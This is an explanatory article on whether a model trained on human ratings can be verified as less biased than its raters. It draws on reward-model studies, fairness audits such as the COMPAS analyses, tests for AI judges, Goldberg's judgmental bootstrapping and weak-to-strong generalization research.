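# Verifying that a model is less biased than the raters who trained it

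## What does it mean for a model to be less biased than its raters?

Many AI systems make judgments that only people used to make, such as what score an essay deserves, whether a comment breaks a website's rules, or which of two answers to a question is better. Most of these systems learn from raters (or annotators), who label, score or compare thousands of items. Training adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the raters' judgments. If the raters share a bias, such as a preference for long essays, the model can acquire it too, but its bias may be weaker or stronger than theirs.

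A model could be less biased than the people who trained it, which matters to anyone deciding whether to hand a task from people to a machine. To check this claim, we first have to define its terms. "Bias" has several meanings, "the raters" could mean one person or a panel, and for some tasks it is unclear what an unbiased answer would be.

### From labels to a model

The simplest case is a classifier. Raters sort comments into "hateful" and "not hateful", and training pushes the model to give a high probability to the category they chose. Essay scoring works in much the same way, but with numbers. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which two people score each essay and training minimises the squared gap between the model's score and their average. The model ends up estimating the average score that such raters would give to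 similar texts.

Chatbots depend on a less obvious kind of model, the reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the classic recipe, from OpenAI's InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's own answers, between four and nine at a time. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, with a winner and a loser. The reward model gives every answer a single number r, and a standard formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two such numbers into a probability:

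P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88%. Training raises the scores of the answers contractors preferred relative to those they rejected. OpenAI then trained the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, so anything that influenced the contractors' choices could also influence the chatbot. Training pipelines now have many more stages, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still treats the Bradley–Terry reward model as the standard kind.

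To test any of these models, developers set aside some labels during training and check how often the model matches them. InstructGPT's developers split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they had trained on. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reports that most essay-scoring studies also use human ratings as the benchmark. The labels used to judge a model therefore come from the same raters who trained it or from people much like them, so a bias they all share is counted as correct.

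### What a rating is made of

It helps to write a rating as a sum:

rating = right answer + shared bias + rater-specific bias + noise

*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) splits ratings into the right answer, shared bias, rater-specific bias and noise. The paper applies this breakdown to nine language models that rated how far AI could help with the tasks in British jobs, and it fits human raters equally well. The right answer is the rating the item deserves. Shared bias is error in the same direction across all the raters, and its size can differ from item to item. For example, a shared preference for long essays doesn't raise the score of a short one. Rater-specific bias is the systematic error of one rater or group of raters, such as a severe marker's habit of taking off a point. Noise is the part that would change if the same person scored the same essay again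 next week.

Imagine a long essay that deserves a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. Three raters, Ann, Ben and Cleo, each add a point because they like long essays. Ann is also severe, and Cleo is lenient.

| | Right answer | Shared bias | Rater-specific bias | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 6 |
| Cleo | 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

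The raters' individual differences cancel exactly in this example, but with three real raters they would cancel only in part. A thousand more raters with the same taste for length would still average 5, which test theorists would call the essay's "true score". Ann gave the essay the score it deserved only because her severity happened to offset her fondness for length. The shared bias can't be detected from the scores 4, 6 and 5 alone, because three raters without it could have given the same scores to an essay that deserved a 5.

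Rater-specific bias can be very large. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) analysed 239,521 expert ratings of biomedical papers. Differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for 26% of the variance, and differences between the papers for 18%. When the model also allowed for judges weighing attributes such as novelty differently, judges accounted for 61%, and papers and journals together for 7%. Following Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors, they class these differences as kinds of noise, although they are systematic for each judge, and conclude that "the problem is noise, not bias". The data support that conclusion for the gender and world-region biases they tested, each of which explained less than 1% of the variance. But splitting up variance cannot rule out a bias that all the judges share. If the bias raises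 all papers' ratings equally, it adds no variance, and if it raises only some, it looks like a difference in quality. Henseke and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own study. Averaging nine raters raised the reliability of their ratings from 0.75 to 0.96, but that 0.96 would include any error common to all nine.

### Four meanings of "bias"

Bias, in the most direct sense, is a systematic error, such as giving an essay an extra point for length. Noise doesn't count because it averages out over many essays.

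People who worry about discrimination usually use "bias" to mean errors that fall more heavily on one group than on another. For example, a hate-speech filter might wrongly flag 10% of the harmless posts in one dialect and 5% in another. Measuring this requires knowing which posts are harmless. In *Testing Relative Fairness in Human Decisions With Machine Learning*, Yu and Xi (2021) discuss a well-known finding that raters, and models trained on their labels, flag posts in African American English more often. They point out that without ground truth, nobody can tell whether the raters are biased against the dialect or the posts in those datasets are more offensive on average. One way to avoid needing ground truth is to measure associations, as Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) do in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*. They compare how strongly an image classifier's label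 "bike" is associated with "man" and with "woman". However, a gap between the two may simply reflect who was riding the bikes in the photographs.

In a third sense, bias is sensitivity to an irrelevant detail. The test uses a counterfactual pair, two versions of an item that differ only in something that shouldn't matter, such as padding or the writer's name. It doesn't require knowing what score an essay deserves, only that padding shouldn't change the score.

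In its loosest sense, "bias" includes incoherence, where a judge's answers are inconsistent with one another. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes people who prefer A to B, B to C, and then C to A, which happens when different qualities dominate different comparisons. If the choices are meant to track overall quality, at least one of them must be wrong, but the cycle alone doesn't show which.

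A model can improve on one of these and get worse on another. Suppose the raters overrate every essay by one point, and a model trained on their scores corrects the error completely for native speakers but only halfway for everyone else. If the two groups wrote equal numbers of essays, the average error drops from one point to a quarter of a point, while the gap between the groups grows from zero to half a point.

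A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each answer one number, so it cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if the people who trained it did. This design makes it more coherent than they are, but it may still be more biased in other ways. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four such models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Averaged over the five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences and at +0.36 with the reward models'. In the training data, when only one of two answers used jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, so the models seem to have magnified a weak tendency. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected the human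 judgments on the test pairs separately, so the comparison is not strictly with the raters behind the training data.

Attempts to remove one bias can affect others. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), methods aimed at racial bias lowered models' scores on race by 1.70 points and on professions by 3.20. The score combines stereotyping with basic language ability, so a drop needn't mean more stereotyping. *Judging the Judges* (2026) examined AI models that grade other models' answers. Swapping the order of the answers to reduce position bias changed the models' style bias by at most 0.06 in either direction and their length bias by at most 0.16. For comparison, one model's style bias was 0.68 before any remedy. None of the remedies tested reliably reduced length bias in every model.

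### Less biased than whom?

Although the ideal is no bias, one reason to compare a model with people is that people are the alternative. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020) reports an experiment on decisions to adopt AI. Some participants read an op-ed arguing that a biased algorithm is still worth using if the human decisions it replaces are more biased. Others read that AI can never be fully cleansed of bias and is best avoided. Anyone who makes the first argument needs to state the comparison exactly, naming the bias, the population of items, and the people the model is compared with. An example is "On essays from this year's school-leaving exam, 200 words of padding raise the model's score by less than they raise the average single rater's." If any of the three is missing, the claim can be true on one reading and false on another.

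Whether a model counts as less biased than its raters can depend on what it is compared with. On long essays like the one in the table, Ann's systematic error is 0, Ben's is +1 and Cleo's is +2. A model with a systematic error of +0.5 is less biased than the average single rater (1 point off) and the panel's average score (also 1 point off), but more biased than Ann.

Averaging the scores of a panel reduces noise but leaves shared bias in place, so a panel is harder to beat than a single rater on accuracy but no harder to beat on shared bias. This makes it easy to mistake a steadier model for a less biased one. Uto simulated raters whose errors were purely random, with no built-in shared bias. At a fairly high noise level, a perfect scorer's agreement with the two-rater average was 0.89, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, while a scorer as noisy as one human would reach about 0.75.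 The perfect scorer did much better only because it was less noisy, since the raters had no shared bias.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, score a model, and panels of raters of increasing size, against other raters' labels. The model's "rater equivalence" is the number of raters whose combined judgment does as well as the model. They add that a model could beat a three-person panel overall and still do worse on, say, assignments by female students, so a high rater equivalence doesn't rule out a particular bias. The comparison also depends on who supplied the reference score. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French exams, automated systems outperformed individual human raters on every measure. But each rater typically supplied half of the reference score in one set of essays and at most a tenth in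 another, and the human raters did worse on the second set, where their own marks counted for less.

Bharadwaj and colleagues drew the questions for three of their five features from single-sentence English queries to a chatbot, so their findings about jargon may not hold for legal advice, which sometimes needs it.

Yu and Xi propose a comparison that doesn't require knowing the right answers. They subtract one set of decisions from another on the same items and check whether the average difference is the same for each group. Applied to the model that corrected native speakers' essays fully and the others halfway, the test would correctly show that the model favours non-native speakers by half a point relative to the raters. But the same differences would appear if the model were perfect and the raters had been half a point harsher on non-native speakers, so the test can detect a relative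 bias but not whether it comes from the model or the raters.

### When no fact settles the matter

The discussion so far assumes that the essay deserves a 4. Some tasks clearly do have a correct answer. A tumour is present or it isn't, as Resnick and colleagues note, and a biopsy can eventually confirm it. For such tasks, "less biased" has its ordinary meaning, systematically closer to the truth, even if nobody ever learns the truth. For other tasks, the correct answer may or may not depend on the raters. A platform may hold that its written policy determines whether a comment is "dehumanizing", so that a split among raters only shows that the case is hard. Or it may regard a comment that 60% of raters object to as somewhat dehumanizing, and one that 90% object to as very dehumanizing.

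Someone who doubts that questions about essays or insults have right answers can still say that raters make mistakes by their own standards. A less biased model is then one that comes closer to what they would say with more time and better information. *Justice After Identity* (2026) applies this idea to human values in general, treating people's preferences as evidence about what AI should do but not as the final standard. Its model is reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and particular judgments against each other until they fit. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) has a more modest version, which separates the answers a rater would stably endorse from those the rater recorded. If Ben would lower his 6 once somebody pointed out the padding, then a model that ignores padding is less biased than Ben by his own standard. The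 weakness of this approach is that it leaves open how much time and which information raters should get. Two raters may also reflect for a month and end up further apart. And a prejudice that survives reflection no longer counts as a bias, which many people will find hard to accept.

A third position is that there is no single target. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) defines subjectivity as the existence of several valid ground truths, but allows that some disagreement is error caused by inattention or misread instructions. Researchers call the wider approach perspectivism. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, which may weight raters differently but still reduces their answers to one label, from a strong form, which keeps the whole spread of opinion. Under the strong form, much of what the table lists as rater-specific bias no longer counts as error,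 so Ann's severity is treated as one of the standards people hold.

On this view, a model can still be less biased than its raters if it represents the target population's opinions more accurately than they do. Suppose 60% of a site's users would find a comment dehumanizing, but 90% of the raters do because most of them came from one group. A model that estimates 65% is less biased than the panel, but it couldn't express this split if it could only answer yes or no. Anyone claiming that a model is less biased also needs to specify whose opinions make up the target, since the site's users and the country's adults may differ.

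Shared bias doesn't disappear either. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling and argues that the field wrongly treats disagreement as noise. It also describes poorly paid raters who give the answer they think the client wants, because an unusual answer may cost them money. Labels collected that way are all skewed in the same direction, and even an accurate record of them would misstate what the raters think.

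## Why can't agreement with the raters' labels settle the question?

Suppose a company has 500 job applicants from group A and 500 from group B, and half of each group is qualified. Raters label every applicant "qualified" or "unqualified". Their only mistake is to label 50 qualified members of group B "unqualified", so they label 250 people "qualified" in group A but only 200 in group B.

We can compare a copying model, which reproduces all of the raters' decisions, with a perfect model, which accepts everyone who is qualified and no one else.

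| | Copying model | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the raters' labels | 100% | 95% |
| People labelled "unqualified" in A whom it accepts | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| People labelled "unqualified" in B whom it accepts | 0 of 300 | 50 of 300 |
| True accuracy | 95% | 100% |
| Qualified members of B whom it rejects | 50 of 250 | 0 of 250 |

An auditor who has only the raters' labels can't fill in the bottom two rows. In the top three, the perfect model looks less accurate than the copying model and seems biased towards B, because it appears to accept 17% of B's unqualified applicants and none of A's. The copying model looks flawless, although it turns away one in five of B's qualified applicants. More labels from the same raters would contain the same mistake.

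### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose instead that those 50 people really are unqualified. Group B then has only 200 qualified members, and neither the raters nor the model that copies them made any mistakes. The other model accepts 50 unqualified people, all from B, so it is biased.

The auditor sees the same applications, labels and model outputs in both worlds. Any statistic calculated from those data, such as accuracy, correlation or error rates by group, therefore has the same value in both. But the less biased model is different in each world, so no such statistic can identify it.

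The problem can also be written as an equation. If the raters never accept anyone unqualified, then in each group:

share labelled qualified = share truly qualified × (1 − share of qualified people rejected)

For group B, the left side is 40%, which equals 50% × (1 − 20%) if the raters are biased and 40% × (1 − 0%) if they are right. The data and the stated assumptions fix this product but not its two factors, so they don't determine a single value for the raters' bias. In statistical terms, the bias is not identifiable.

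The auditor needs assumptions or information beyond one set of labels. If the company knows that A and B are equally qualified, and that the raters judged A correctly, then the raters must have missed 50 qualified people in B. But the labels don't show which 50 of the 300 rejected people those are, so a model that accepts 50 of them might have picked the wrong ones. Disagreement among raters also limits how accurate they can all be, and gold-standard labels for a sample of applicants would show who was right about that sample.

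### Separating what people want from their mistakes

The same difficulty arises when the target is what raters value rather than a fact about applicants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner" p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

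Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in any situation. Even then, the behaviour is compatible with any goal, because any goal can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

A rater who always picks the longer of two answers may want accurate answers and mistake length for thoroughness. She could also like long answers and choose without error, or hate them and always choose the opposite of what she wants. All three explanations predict the same choices.

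Preferring the simplest account of a person's behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because it favours the account in which she makes no mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goal. Any account that fits must generate the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. "She wants exactly what she does, and does it perfectly" adds very little to a description of what she does, so it is one of the simplest accounts available. A realistic account needs more detail, such as how strong each bias is and when it appears. Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite, since reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

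These results depend on a programming language that can express such operations briefly. The claim that realistic accounts are more complex is a conjecture, which the paper supports only with informal arguments.

One reply is to assume, as the Bradley–Terry model behind most reward models does, that people usually choose what they value more, with random slips. This assumption gives an answer, but it counts every systematic error as a preference, so if raters mistake length for quality, it treats length as something they value. Another reply is that apparent biases may be sensible uses of limited time and attention. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely hard to work out in practice, and that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

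A stronger reply is that people judge one another's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable, and that people didn't learn these from observation alone. They also mention a promising early attempt to learn the planner by first assuming that a person is roughly rational and then adapting to fit systematic errors.

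The theorem still allows preferences to be separated from mistakes, but only if someone supplies an assumption. A weak assumption, such as that people don't consistently act against their own goals, rules out the possibility that a rater who favors long answers secretly hates them. But it doesn't settle whether she likes length or mistakes it for quality, which an auditor of a reward model needs to know.

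### When fairness seems to cost accuracy

Scoring models against biased labels can also make it look as though fairness reduces accuracy when it doesn't. In the applicant example, the copying model accepts 50% of A and 40% of B. Replacing it with the perfect model closes that gap. Accuracy on the raters' labels falls from 100% to 95%, but accuracy measured against the truth rises from 95% to 100%.

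Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) examined this in *Unlocking Fairness*. *How to be fair?* (2024) reports that they added increasing amounts of bias to a dataset and scored models on both fair and unfair versions. They concluded that the idea of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness is false. Their models performed less well under selection bias, where the data leave out some kinds of people. Of the methods designed to improve fairness, only a semi-supervised one, which also learns from unlabelled examples, still performed well.

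Wick and his co-authors could score models on fair labels because they had added the bias themselves, but an auditor with real data usually has no fair labels to use. The Wick result means that a drop in accuracy on biased labels needn't count against a model, but it doesn't make the drop evidence in the model's favour. If the 50 disputed applicants are unqualified, the five-point drop is a real loss of accuracy.

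### How much label bias would change the conclusion?

An auditor who can't measure the raters' bias can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how large that bias would have to be to overturn a finding. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) presents a version for biased labels, and the applicant example shows how it works.

The finding to test is that the perfect model favours B, because it accepts 50 of the 300 people in B whom the raters labelled unqualified. The auditor begins by assuming that the raters wrongly rejected some number of people in B, h, and accepted nobody who was unqualified. That leaves 300 − h people who really are unqualified. The model's true error rate on them is lowest if all h were among the 50 it accepted, and highest if none were:

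(50 − h) / (300 − h) ≤ true error rate ≤ 50 / (300 − h)

If h is 25, the error rate lies between 9% and 18%, so the model still favours B. If h is 50, the range is 0% to 20%, and the apparent bias might not exist. The finding stands if the raters wrongly rejected fewer than 50 people. Fifty such mistakes would mean they missed a fifth of B's qualified members, and the auditor has to judge whether that is plausible.

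Fogliato and colleagues applied this method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Critics replied that it was well calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates. Both sides relied on arrest records, but some people reoffend without being caught, and police may catch members of one group more often. The same mathematics applies when the labels come from raters instead of arrest records.

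To keep the analysis simple, Fogliato and colleagues assumed that there were no false arrests and that the records for black defendants were correct. They then varied the share of white defendants who had reoffended without being arrested. If that share were 12%, white and black defendants would have reoffended at the same rate. The gaps in COMPAS's error rates would still be larger than they appeared for most ways of spreading those hidden reoffenders across high and low scores.

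The calibration finding was fragile. COMPAS would have failed a standard statistical test of calibration with just 20 hidden reoffenders, all with a score of 8 out of 10. Placing them all at one score is an extreme case, but the number needed rose only to 30 when at most a tenth of the white reoffenders at each score could be hidden.

In the second dataset, which covered people sentenced in Pennsylvania, a tool that Fogliato and colleagues built seemed to overestimate the risk posed by white offenders. If 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest, that could explain the whole discrepancy.

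Whether such a figure is realistic depends on the offence. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, while black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing plays little part in arrests.

The main drawback is that the ranges can be very wide. COMPAS scored about 0.69 at ranking white defendants by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 12% hidden reoffenders, the true figure could be from 0.51 to 0.84. Stronger assumptions about who escapes arrest narrow the range, but the arrest records can't confirm those assumptions.

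Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, turned this approach into a general method. The auditor draws a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and sets a limit on how often the label differs from the truth. A program then searches all the causal models that fit the graph, the data and that limit, and finds the smallest and largest possible values of a fairness measure. The program reproduced the bounds that Fogliato and colleagues had derived by hand. When Fawkes and colleagues also assumed that label errors don't depend on a person's other characteristics, the bounds narrowed, and the rate at which COMPAS missed reoffenders could be estimated as a single value instead of a range. They warn that an unrealistic assumption can give false reassurance, and recommend running the analysis with few assumptions first.

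They also tried the method on 14 datasets commonly used in fairness research. Small biases were often enough to make a fairness measure uninformative. In one case, with at most 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population missing, the gap in error rates between groups could be as large as the measure allows. Comparing how often a model accepts members of each group was the most robust measure, largely because it doesn't use the labels. But it can't settle the applicant example, where the model that accepts half of each group is perfect in one world and biased in the other.

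### What agreement can show about AI judges

Despite these problems, agreement with people is the usual way to validate AI judges, language models that grade or label material in place of human raters. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. *AccessEval* (2025) used an AI judge to measure disability bias in language models. It validated candidate judges by their correlation with human ratings, which was as high as 0.86. But if the human raters overlooked some kinds of disability bias, a judge that overlooked the same kinds would correlate better with their ratings than a judge that noticed them.

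*Judge's Verdict* (2025), which assessed 54 AI judges, acknowledges that its North American annotators may have brought their own cultural perspective. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes give answers without having a real opinion, and that agreement with such answers is meaningless.

Agreement figures can also mislead. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 AI judges, found that raw agreement overstated their ability to tell good answers from bad by tens of percentage points, because it didn't correct for agreement by chance. A judge can also agree with people more than they agree with each other because researchers compare it with the people's average score, which is less noisy than one person's score. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) gives this as the likely explanation for such a result.

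Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a more careful procedure. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining people's labels. Ties count for both. The test then lowers the person's success rate by an allowance for the model's lower cost, which ranges from 0.1 for crowd workers to 0.2 for experts. The model beats that person if its own success rate is significantly higher than this reduced rate, and it passes if it beats at least half the people. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompting.

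The test measures whether a model can replace a rater, and the result depends on the raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge, by their measure, always gives the majority's label or, for numerical scores, the average. Suppose three crowd workers label the 1,000 applicants, all wrongly rejecting the same 50 people and agreeing on everyone else. The copying model does at least as well as the left-out worker on every applicant, and the perfect model does so on 950. Both pass because of the allowance, but the copying model ranks higher, with a score of 1 against 0.95.

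Calderon and colleagues also ran simulations in which the test reliably detected models that were better than people. But the simulated people made independent random errors, so they had no shared bias for a model to avoid. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) introduced a successor test in *AltRA-Test*. It works even when different people label different items, but they state that it can't detect errors a model shares with the annotators.

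Where shared bias is small, though, passing can be good evidence of accuracy. Omar and colleagues checked their test on a set of images with independent gold labels, which the average annotator matched 94% of the time. They tried 45 combinations of model and prompting method. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

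High agreement also limits how much a model's bias can differ from the raters'. If a model and a panel agree on 95% of 1,000 applicants, they differ on only 50 decisions, so their overall acceptance rates can differ by at most five percentage points. The model therefore can't be much more or less biased than the panel in that respect. The limit is weaker for small groups, since those 50 decisions could include every member of a group of 50. Omar and colleagues found a related problem in a dataset on chatbot safety. Four models passed when compared with all the annotators together, but three failed when compared with Latinx annotators alone.

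To test whether a model outperforms people, rather than whether it can replace one of them, Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing both the model's labels and the people's labels with gold labels, and removing the allowance. In their example, a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60, but only one of the three people.

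## Can a model trained on biased labels become less biased at all?

A model trained on biased labels can become less biased, but not by matching the labels more closely. Training to minimise squared error moves the model towards the raters' average score, which was 5 for the long essay that Ann, Ben and Cleo scored. Predicting 4, the score the essay deserves, would raise the total squared error against their three scores from 2 to 5, so training pushes the model towards their shared preference for length.

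The same thing happens when each essay has only one rater, as long as the model sees many similar essays. With enough data and a flexible enough model, its score for an essay approaches

right answer + shared bias

Training on many similar essays averages out the random noise in their marks. It also averages out differences between raters, provided that essays are assigned to raters at random. If one severe rater marked all the science essays, the model would learn to mark science essays severely.

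A model can gain a lot of accuracy this way without reducing the shared bias. Suppose the shared bias on long essays is 1 point, and that rater-specific bias and noise each have a variance of 1. A single rater's average squared error is then 1² + 1 + 1 = 3, while the model's is 1, all of it from the shared bias.

### Models of clinicians

Psychologists were studying this effect decades before chatbots under the name judgmental bootstrapping, which means replacing a judge with a formula fitted to that judge's own decisions. The classic study, Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged from the personality-test profiles of 861 patients how likely each was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg calculated the 11 weights on the test's scales that best reproduced the clinician's ratings. He then compared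 the clinicians and their formulas with the patients' recorded diagnoses, which he had not used to build the formulas.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical clinician | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Simple actuarial formula | 0.44 |

The model did better than the clinician it was copying in 25 of 29 cases. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72% of the comparisons. A formula applies the same weights every time, which removes the day-to-day inconsistency in a clinician's judgment. Modelling the average judgment of all 29 clinicians did not improve on that average, because averaging had already removed most of the noise.

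Goldberg's equations also show what the models couldn't fix. Leaving out a small term for non-linear patterns, a judge's accuracy is

G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Here G measures how closely the judge's weights match the best weights, Rₑ how well the best weighted sum of the scales predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ how consistently the judge applies those weights. Replacing the judge with a formula raises Rₛ to 1 but doesn't change G. For the typical clinician, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, so the model's accuracy was their product, 0.31.

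If the clinicians' mistaken weights had been individual quirks, averaging 29 clinicians would have brought G close to 1. G reached only 0.72, so the clinicians must have shared much of the error. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser: if judges have "common misconceptions" about which information matters, a model of them will reproduce those misconceptions. Correlations also can't detect a bias that shifts every rating equally. If every clinician had rated every patient two steps too psychotic, all the numbers in the table would be unchanged.

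Later reviews confirm the gain in accuracy. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled results from 259 judgment tasks and found that judges' answers had an average correlation of 0.55 with the correct answer, compared with 0.64 for models of those judges. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, also found that models did better overall, especially when the researchers checked them against an objective criterion. In one of the exceptions, clinicians estimated patients' IQ from inkblot tests, and the models' correlations with the real scores were 0.14 to 0.17 lower than the clinicians'. A weighted sum loses any skill that depends on more complicated patterns. A modern neural network can keep more of that skill, but it can also copy more complicated biases.

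### What could make a shared bias shrink

A shared bias shrinks if something stops the model from learning all of it. The simplest case is a bias that depends on information the model doesn't have. Suppose raters mark handwritten essays and favour neat handwriting, but the model is given only typed text. Unless neatness correlates with something in the text, such as good spelling, the model can't learn the preference, which only adds noise to its training labels.

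Regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting complicated or extreme patterns, can have a similar effect. It helps most when the bias is harder to learn than the task, so it helps less with a preference for long essays, which is very easy to learn.

The third possibility is that the model draws on knowledge from pretraining. A language model is trained on a huge amount of text before it is trained on any raters' labels, so it may already distinguish good arguments from padding. The labels then only have to indicate which of its existing concepts to use, and the model might learn to use the concept the raters meant to apply instead of their imperfect version of it.

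Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A small model stood in for the human raters. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. Their main measure was the share of the gap in accuracy that the student recovered:

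gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding a training term that rewarded confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

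The students recovered much less of the gap, usually only about 10%, when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the task closest to the work of human raters. The "correct answers" for this task were people's actual preferences, so even full recovery would have kept any bias those people shared.

A student is more likely to copy its supervisor's errors when those errors are easy to learn. Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels with the same number of mistakes in different places. Students often kept improving during training when the mistakes were random, but they picked up the mistakes much faster when these were on the longest texts. In a simpler experiment, the supervisor made errors because it used only some of the features available to the student. The student could easily imitate these errors and hardly improved on its supervisor.

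Large models had trouble copying the mistakes of small ones, and larger students copied fewer of them. But Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably know a great deal about how people behave, so they may find human mistakes easier to copy than those of a small model. This makes the success on language tasks less reassuring about human bias.

### Which errors does a student inherit?

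Later research has tried to explain when students do better than their supervisors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 pairs of supervisors and students on 15 tasks. Students improved more when their mistakes before training differed from their supervisors'. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it fell to −0.35 after accounting for differences in accuracy.

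Students trained on the supervisor's labels correctly answered 72% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but the strong model got right after training on correct answers, so they had avoided many of the supervisor's mistakes. They also correctly answered 42% of the questions that only the supervisor had got right, which shows that they had learned something from it.

A student is therefore most likely to avoid its raters' bias if it doesn't already share it. That is a problem if the student has already learned its raters' misconceptions from people's writing. It may also be a growing problem when the raters are AI models. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

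The mix of training examples also affects whether a model can become less biased than its labels. Cows usually appear on grass in photographs, so a model may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when a supervisor with this flaw labels images for a stronger student. In their mathematical model, a student given enough labels always beats its supervisor if unusual cases, such as cows on sand, are equally common in both training sets. If they aren't, the student can fail to improve on its supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference in frequency grows.

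Experiments on image classification supported the theory. Liu and colleagues also found that retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a method less sensitive to wrong labels, was a partial remedy. By analogy, a panel that learned to mark mainly from native speakers' essays could be a poor source of labels for a set with many essays by non-native speakers.

Li and Cai (2026) argue more generally in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so a supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how useful its labels are. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student trained on one set's labels has an error of 3, and the student trained on the other's has an error of 6.

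Filtering can also reduce accuracy by removing something the supervisor got right. Li and Cai describe a supervisor that relies on a feature the student can't represent. If that feature is misleading, a student trained on the supervisor's labels has a squared error 3 points lower than the supervisor's. If it is informative, the student's error is 1 point higher. As with the disputed job applicants, the data are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires some correct answers.

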